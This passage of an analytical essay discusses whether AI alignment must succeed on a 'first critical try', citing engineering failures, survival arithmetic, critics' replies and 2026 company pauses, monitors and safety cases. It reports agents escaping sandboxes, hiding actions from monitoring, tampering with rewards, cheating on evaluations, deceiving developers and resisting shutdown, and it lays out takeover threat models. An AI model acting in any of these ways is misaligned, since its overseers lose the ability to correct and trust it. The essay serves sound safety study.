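The trial tells you little because it doesn't offer Bob the choice that matters. This problem is different from evaluation awareness, since Bob's town is real and he may believe that nobody is testing him.

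Developers could try to fake that choice by convincing a weaker model that it can take over, then training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests a model gullible enough to be fooled, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers could instead study what happens inside a model and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and another of how those minds change as they become more capable. Nobody could test either theory without taking the risk that the theories were meant to remove.

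They compare such theories to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in 100 million. At 90% of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the right answer. Before Einstein, the warning signs were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have needed great resolve to forbid an interstellar flight on that basis.

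### Space probes and a line of forts

Engineers already have some experience of projects that they can't test in full or repair afterwards. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, draws on several of them. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine prepared to fire. NASA had experience from earlier probes, and it knew the relevant physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network. It could test equipment in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but it could not recreate eleven months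 of weightlessness there.

Engineers could fix mistakes on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a repair mechanism protects a distant machine only while the mechanism itself works. The equivalent failure in AI would be a system that resisted its developers' attempts to retrain it or switch it off.

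His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners had studied the First World War carefully. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give France time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through the forest quickly, and France fell.

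Yudkowsky disputes the claim that developers will get many attempts at alignment because they will build many models. He compares their position to that of France, which had only one chance to prepare for war with Germany even though its soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers. Similarly, a shoe start-up can redesign its shoes repeatedly but run out of money only once. In learning-curve terms, the unit he counts is the transition to superintelligence, which he thinks humanity will make only once. Developers can complete billions of queries and dozens of training runs, but nobody can estimate a learning curve from a single transition.

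He chose examples that ended badly, so they can't show how often such projects fail. Viking 1 had already worked on Mars for six years. Germany's attack through the Ardennes was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. The examples do show that a project can have experience, tests and sound theory and still fail.

### How many failures could humanity afford?

Failures can be dangerous even if most of them are survivable. Suppose a safety technique matures only after its developers have learned from n failures, and each failure has a probability q of being terminal, meaning that nobody recovers from it. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through them all is

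(1 − q)^n

If each failure has a 5% chance of being terminal, the chance of surviving 20 failures is 36%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of surviving all 20 is 98%.

A learning curve makes this worse, because each further percentage fall in cost requires twice as much experience. If failures are the unit of experience, every doubling squares the chance of survival:

| Failures needed | Survival if q = 5% | Survival if q = 1% | Survival if q = 0.1% |
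|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% | 92% |
| 160 | 0.03% | 20% | 85% |

On an 80% curve, going from 20 failures to 160 would cut the cost of the technique roughly in half. If q is 0.1%, the additional failures would also raise the risk to everyone by 13 percentage points.

The chance that a failure cannot be survived may also rise as AI systems become more capable. If it grows by the same factor each time, from 0.1% for the first failure to 5% for the twentieth, the chance of surviving all 20 is 76%. About two-thirds of the risk comes from the last five failures. Developers therefore have good reason to learn early, on weak systems.

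Developers may learn less from early failures, however. If a failure in a weak system taught them only a tenth as much about strong ones, they would need 200 early failures instead of 20. Even if each had only a 0.1% chance of being unsurvivable, the chance of surviving them all would fall to 82%. If they learned a hundredth as much, they would need 2,000, and the chance would fall to 14%. If they could learn nothing from weak systems about some part of the problem, no number of early failures would be enough, and they would still face a critical try in Yudkowsky's sense.

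Nobody knows the real values of n and q or can infer them from past incidents. None of the 44 agent incidents that METR had documented was terminal. By the 3/n rule, that record alone is compatible with a chance of up to 7% that any given incident is terminal. The true chance for those systems is surely far lower because they were too weak to defeat humanity, but that reason doesn't apply to stronger systems. The absence of terminal incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could have compiled the list if one had occurred.

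### What can people learn beforehand?

Paul Christiano, who helped popularise the idea of an alignment tax, replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can deliberately build small models that show alignment failures, and they can try to meet standards for understanding neural networks that they can't yet meet. They can even study in advance a model's tendency to behave well in order to deceive its developers.

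Christiano's optimism is limited because he expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Engineers usually have to solve a problem before their product will work, but he thinks nothing will force AI companies to solve alignment until it is too late. He therefore thinks the lack of retries makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

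Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, added in a comment that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this, because the agents' written reasoning exposed them. But catching clumsy deception helps only if developers then remove the tendency to deceive. If they train away only the examples they catch, they may select for the hidden faults Wentworth described.

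In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) separates several ideas that people tend to combine under the phrase "first critical try". He points out that calling something a critical try doesn't establish how likely failure is. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try at assuming it isn't poisoned, yet people don't worry about it. Developers can also learn from failures that aren't existential, for instance by catching an AI system that attempts to take over. And people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous. In Carlsmith's view, the real worry is that such practice might not be possible with AI, and that claim needs its own argument.

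Yudkowsky's 2026 post partly answers such replies. He denies ever saying that people can learn nothing beforehand. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, and without them the Mars Observer would probably have failed sooner, but NASA hadn't learned enough. In the discussion below the post, one supporter compares the critics to a man whose partner asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent. He answers that selling paintings brings in money, which is true but doesn't tell her whether they will earn enough.

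This is a fair correction, but it doesn't show that developers will learn too little. Marks, replying in the same discussion, says that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially lower that chance. How much it helps depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks and another commenter conclude that their disagreement with Yudkowsky is one of degree, and that historical analogies can't settle it.

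### How far would the lessons carry?

No direct evidence can exist on whether alignment methods keep working once an AI system could defeat humanity, because no such system exists. Researchers can only study how well lessons carry over between weaker systems, and the results are mixed.

Christiano doubts that a method will have to survive a single large jump in capability. He expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so a method only has to work for slightly more capable systems each time, and developers can adjust it along the way. If he is right, past small steps are relevant evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini proposed a rule for reliability under which 18 successful steps would justify about 95% confidence that another similar step will succeed.

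Yudkowsky replies that the decisive step would differ from the others because it gives a system an option it never had before, however little its abilities change. Someone who reliably returns ten dollars may not return a billion, even with the same character and intelligence, because they can judge when stealing is worth it. He thinks the decisive step is a much larger change than the move from NASA's test chambers to space.

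The comparison with money is strongest for a system that already has its own aims and would pursue them given the chance. A person who has never wanted to steal doesn't become a thief when the sum gets large enough. If developers could establish that a weak system has no such aims, the new option would matter less, although they would still need to know that its aims would stay the same as it became more capable. Most of the disagreement about transfer therefore concerns whether researchers can learn a model's aims as well as its behavior.

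Daniel Kokotajlo lists more ordinary ways in which the critical system might differ from its predecessors. It might use a new architecture or training process, since developers often test several improvements separately and then combine them. A large group of AI systems doing research together would also encounter ideas and arguments that no test had included, and these might change the group's aims. He compares this to running a car for a day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years through dust and snow. Developers can check some of these differences now by testing whether today's models keep their aims when they work in large groups on long tasks.

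Developers could collect better evidence by writing down, before each new model, which alignment failures they expect and which fixes should still work. A long record of correct predictions would support Christiano and Marks, especially if it included large changes in training, when lessons are most likely to stop applying. Frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky.

### How gradual is the approach?

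Small steps give developers more chances to notice that a method is failing. Christiano argues that AI systems are unlikely to conceal great abilities for long, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, and training selects against systems that don't. He expects that before any system can do something extraordinary, an earlier one will have done something slightly less extraordinary. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

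The record so far supports Christiano on capability. Successive leaders on Epoch AI's index seem to have advanced in steps rather than in one sudden jump. But gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano thinks that only a few years may separate weak systems from very strong ones, and that a takeover could well look like an abrupt coup. Yudkowsky points out that the German army also crossed the border one battalion at a time, and France still didn't have time to rebuild its defences.

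Suppose each new model is 10% more capable than the last, by some measure, and a model's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises from 1% to 99% as its capability grows by 50%. A developer releasing a model every 75 days would cross that range in a little over four releases, or less than eleven months, even though no single release would look like a large jump.

Behaviour can also change more suddenly than ability. A system that wanted power and judged its chances well might cooperate while its chance of success was 40% and rebel once that chance reached 60%, and its developers would have seen nothing wrong until then. A system that judged its chances badly might try too early and fail, which would give a warning. If each of 20 independently trained systems had a 10% chance of making such a mistake, there would be an 88% chance of at least one warning. But if all 20 were copies of one model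 with the same judgment, the chance would be close to 10%, so the number of deployed systems is a poor guide to how much warning people would get.

A gradual approach may also lead to several critical tries. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo describes generations of AI systems that each help to build the next, with humans playing a shrinking part. An earlier generation might be able to escape human control without knowing how to align its successors, which would make the next generation another critical try. Kokotajlo would give a single critical try about a two-thirds chance of success if the only other problem were the usual optimism of people running a project. At those odds, the chance that two independent tries both succeed is 44%. Because companies are also racing one another and understand their systems poorly, he puts the chance of failure under their current plans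 at roughly 80% or 90%. These numbers are personal judgments, and his overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on rules that change the situation.

### Would one failure be final?

A critical try exists only if some AI system, or group of systems, could win. Carlsmith calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. He distinguishes four forms of it:

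| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks this is |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent, alone | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Several agents working together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, though people could limit how agents communicate |
| Several agents acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because limiting communication isn't enough |
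| Several agents acting separately over a long time | They all seek power, but at different times | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to correct each failure |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single system from ever gaining the first kind of advantage. But if the only way to restrain one powerful system is to use others, those others may together have the second kind. He thinks research on how AI systems coordinate is neglected, and hopes preventing coordination could help for a while. The unauthorised message boards at OpenAI suggest coordination will be difficult to prevent.

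Christiano also doubts that a single failure would doom everyone. By the time an AI system can easily overpower humanity with some new technology, he expects other AI systems either to have already killed people by more ordinary means or to have greatly advanced human research. In the second case, defenders would have much better tools than today. This makes a sudden defeat by one system less likely, but the first case is itself an earlier disaster.

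The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence and recommend resilience, or preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that a company wouldn't let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. A system that misunderstood its instructions would fail those earlier trials. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero.

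Trials in less important roles should catch a system that is incompetent or takes its instructions too literally. They are less likely to catch one that behaves like Bob in the mock dictatorship, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for. Their argument therefore depends on how well those tests work, which is less certain as systems get better at recognising when they are being tested.

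The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that controlling AI systems is enough even if they aren't aligned, and objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority. Bostrom's example of the atomic bomb illustrates the second objection. The scientists of 1945 couldn't have dismissed the risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere merely because its true probability might be zero, even though it was in fact zero. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

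The break-ins of 2026 offer some support for resilience, since the damage was limited even where the victims had noticed nothing. But none of the agents was trying to gain lasting control, so the incidents show only that society can recover from agents of that ability when their aims are narrow.

Some failures could be irreversible but survivable. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and an AI system that copied itself onto many computers might be just as hard to remove. People could keep working on alignment after such an event, but in worse conditions, just as the French could keep resisting after 1940 but had an occupying army to drive out. Several such failures could use up the resources needed to recover from the next one.

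If people relied on many AI systems to keep one another in check, the whole arrangement would be a critical try, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Its safety would depend on whether the systems had the same faults. Researchers can investigate this beforehand, much as Knight and Leveson looked for shared weaknesses in separately written programs. They could give models from different companies the same opportunities to misbehave and count how many did. But unlike Knight and Leveson's programs, AI models might behave differently once the test was over.

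## Can the missing conditions be created on purpose?

Aviation's safety record is partly the result of deliberate choices. Manufacturers held back new materials until they understood them, and American officials promised immunity to pilots who reported their own mistakes. In 2026 AI companies and governments began trying comparable measures, which slow work somewhat and cost some money.

### Holding the design still

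A company can keep its design stable for longer by postponing the next model or freezing part of the process that produces it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training so that its safeguards could catch up (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar pauses and an earlier freeze. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and resumed 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic then postponed its next large model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

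| Company and start | What it stopped | Length | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Rebuilt the software and repaired faulty tasks |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Secured its research systems and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards on smaller runs |
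| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Built a detector for escape attempts |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Had agents attack its own defences |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Moved staff to security and monitoring |

Anthropic's April freeze comes closest to a stable design. A training environment is a set of tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It stopped all changes, wrote a common specification and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The freeze resembles the standardisation that helped French reactor builders. The freeze did not prevent the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July,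 and reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, but Anthropic suspects the effort prevented worse incidents.

Pausing a training run gives a company time but no experience, so the benefit depends on what its staff do during the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter rules and had to pause it again 23 days later. During the second pause, OpenAI's own agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. The pauses clearly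 improved containment. It is harder to tell whether they improved alignment, because OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to work that began long before the pauses.

### How much slower?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours that Saturday. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build its successors, though Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. Hours after the second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*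 (UA.News, 2026).

A 14-day wait slows development by much less than 14 days. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Giving up all such help for two weeks would therefore set Anthropic back about one week, and the actual delay will be shorter because it can keep using older models. By the same reasoning, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay progress by at most 30 to 45 days. That would be a significant change for a company that replaces its leading model every 75 days, whereas a 14-day wait would make little difference.

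Some critics want a far greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver has to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown probably also requires an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

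Competition makes even modest delays difficult. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names profit motives and President Trump's opposition as further obstacles. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its model Mythos out of caution from February to June.

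techtrenches.dev also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run or will see when the run begins, while the company's products kept appearing on schedule. A rival that can't verify a pause has little reason to match it. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, offers four versions of a remedy: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose tests would trigger a pause, and a legal duty. Anthropic's delay belongs to the voluntary version, and Amodei is asking Congress for a legal one.

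Others see little need for any of this. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises Arvind Narayanan's view that the outside world already limits the pace. A self-driving car or booking agent has to learn from failures in real use, which takes time, and few people want to be its test subjects. This is a good reason to expect products to spread gradually, but it applies less to AI research inside a company, which doesn't need customers' consent. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz traces much of the dispute to different expectations about how fast AI will improve by default.

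### Making practice cheap

Since companies train so few frontier models, researchers practise on substitutes. They can deliberately give a model a known fault, study what it does and try out remedies. Anthropic did this by training a large model on 80 of its own environments where earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models Anthropic tested did anything as severe.

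This is strong evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it dangerous in other ways. It also gives researchers a fault whose cause they know. Because the environments came from real training, the fault is closer to a natural one than if Anthropic had scripted the misbehavior. But Anthropic could only choose environments whose flaws somebody had found, so a remedy that works on those 80 may do nothing about flaws that reviewers miss.

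In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead studied ten faults that small public models already had, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 researched each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up, and a monitor checked its code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could read one another's results before trying again.

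The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each test:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. This mean is low if a method does little on any one test. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one test and 2% on another gets 10%, compared with 26% under an ordinary average. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

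For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Training against a single test didn't produce this kind of transfer.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea improved safety while preserving the model's abilities.

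The agents' main advantage, however, was that they could test an idea and revise it, which the people could not do. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per fault. If every method were equally good and scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

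Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, at $4 an hour each and not counting the chips used for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

### Does the practice carry over?

Another experiment came closer to commercial conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Only about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the score covers only the ten chosen faults, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise it.

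Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is serious because later reasoning training undid much of the safety of the model that Huang and colleagues tested. This kind of practice also requires quick results. If a fault took three days to appear, 150 attempts split among five agents would take 90 days, longer than some companies keep a leading model. And the agents can't practise on a fault so new that no test for it exists.

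Faults that researchers implant may not resemble those that arise by accident. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) class experiments on models with implanted faults as proxies. People tend to misjudge how much a proxy reveals about a real system, and no score exists to correct them. Researchers could make the judgement less arbitrary by developing remedies on implanted faults and then testing them, unchanged, on natural faults that another team had kept secret. Even a good result would apply only to systems too weak to present a critical try.

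### Reporting and looking inside

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious failures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's models under both laws.

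These rules focus on grave harm, although California's also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Many near misses may fall outside them. The Medicare portal breach injured nobody, so a 15-day deadline might not have applied, and a report to California would not have reached the Australian government. Anyone can search reports of minor incidents in American aviation, but California plans to publish only yearly summaries without names.

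Aviation's reporting system would need some changes to work for AI. A pilot can stay anonymous because there are thousands of others, but a report about 1,200 agents on a message board would immediately identify the company. Immunity is also easier to justify for an engineer who admits ignoring an alarm than for the engineer's employer. A confidential channel for employees and outside testers, run by a body that doesn't punish them, would keep most of the features that make aviation's system work.

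Outside investigators can find what a company leaves out of its reports. Amodei wants a law that requires public reports of serious incidents and gives independent experts the same access that employees have. The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is too early to judge the results.

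People can report a failure only after someone notices it, and interpretability might help them notice it sooner. OpenAI now runs detectors on its models' internal activity for every token they produce during monitored work. The detectors pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. After a critical alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

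This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors. A company that spends $10 million running agents would spend another $2 million monitoring them. Anthropic's latest filters against misuse add less than 1%, but they check conversations, while OpenAI's system follows agents through long tasks. Detectors have to learn from examples, so they are more likely to recognise familiar misconduct than a new kind. If a company also used the detectors' alarms to set rewards, it might train models to evade detection. Anthropic says it modified its detector to avoid this.

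### Giving defenders a head start

Companies can delay attackers' access to the best tools, though they can't make attackers improve more slowly. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses requests to use those abilities. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

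On OpenAI's tests, Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters and watches high-risk accounts more closely.

Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but this helps only if they use it. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restricting access can protect people for roughly that long at most. People already find flaws in open-source software faster than they repair them. Funding the people who make repairs might therefore improve safety more than another month of restricted access would.

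Restricted access also makes a company's claims harder to check. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who complains that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing security tools and no false-alarm rate. She says outside experts can't validate the company's claims without at least a limited release for independent evaluation. Companies could answer much of this objection by including independent evaluators among the first users.

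None of this slows a threat from the model itself. OpenAI acknowledges that a misaligned model could cause harm during development, before any customer has access to it.

### Could a good enough argument replace experience?

If developers can't practise on the failure that matters most, they might try to show beforehand that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

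In 2026 OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and delayed its largest run until smaller runs had provided some of that evidence. Amodei proposes legally requiring companies to assess the risks before every new training run and before using a model internally. Both measures would move the decision whether to proceed to an earlier point, when stopping is still easy.

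However, a safety case is only as reliable as its evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will pass it once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 5% chance that one shared flaw defeats every test, such as the model detecting that it is being tested, the risk is at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much the tests' errors overlap, and that a safety assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if every individual study is right.

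They expect the problem to get worse as AI agents do more of the research. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents built from the same model will tend to share the same mistakes. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. An aircraft maker's safety case has the same weakness in principle, but it can draw on billions of flying hours in similar aircraft.

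A mathematical proof would remove the need for a record, as it does for error-correcting codes, but it requires an exact statement of what is to be proved. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* concedes that nobody can write such a statement for corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The essay considers whether very careful trial and error could still work. In its scenario, a cautious team has an AI system of about human ability, with readable reasoning, and controls how many copies run. Specialists study its internals, and others set traps to see how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

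The essay estimates that, even with all these advantages, the chance of disaster is 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The essay offers these rough personal guesses only to dispute the claim that failure is certain.

Wentworth, whose essay on iterative design prompted this one, is not persuaded. He argues that training can reward a system for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for problems, but can't directly reward it for doing so. The essay's author replies that a teacher can't see a student's understanding of algebra either, but can make cheating less likely with harder questions and closer supervision. Wentworth answers that people who rely on such indirect signs usually turn out to be measuring something else.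 He thinks most fields with this problem make little real progress unless they find a way around it, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.
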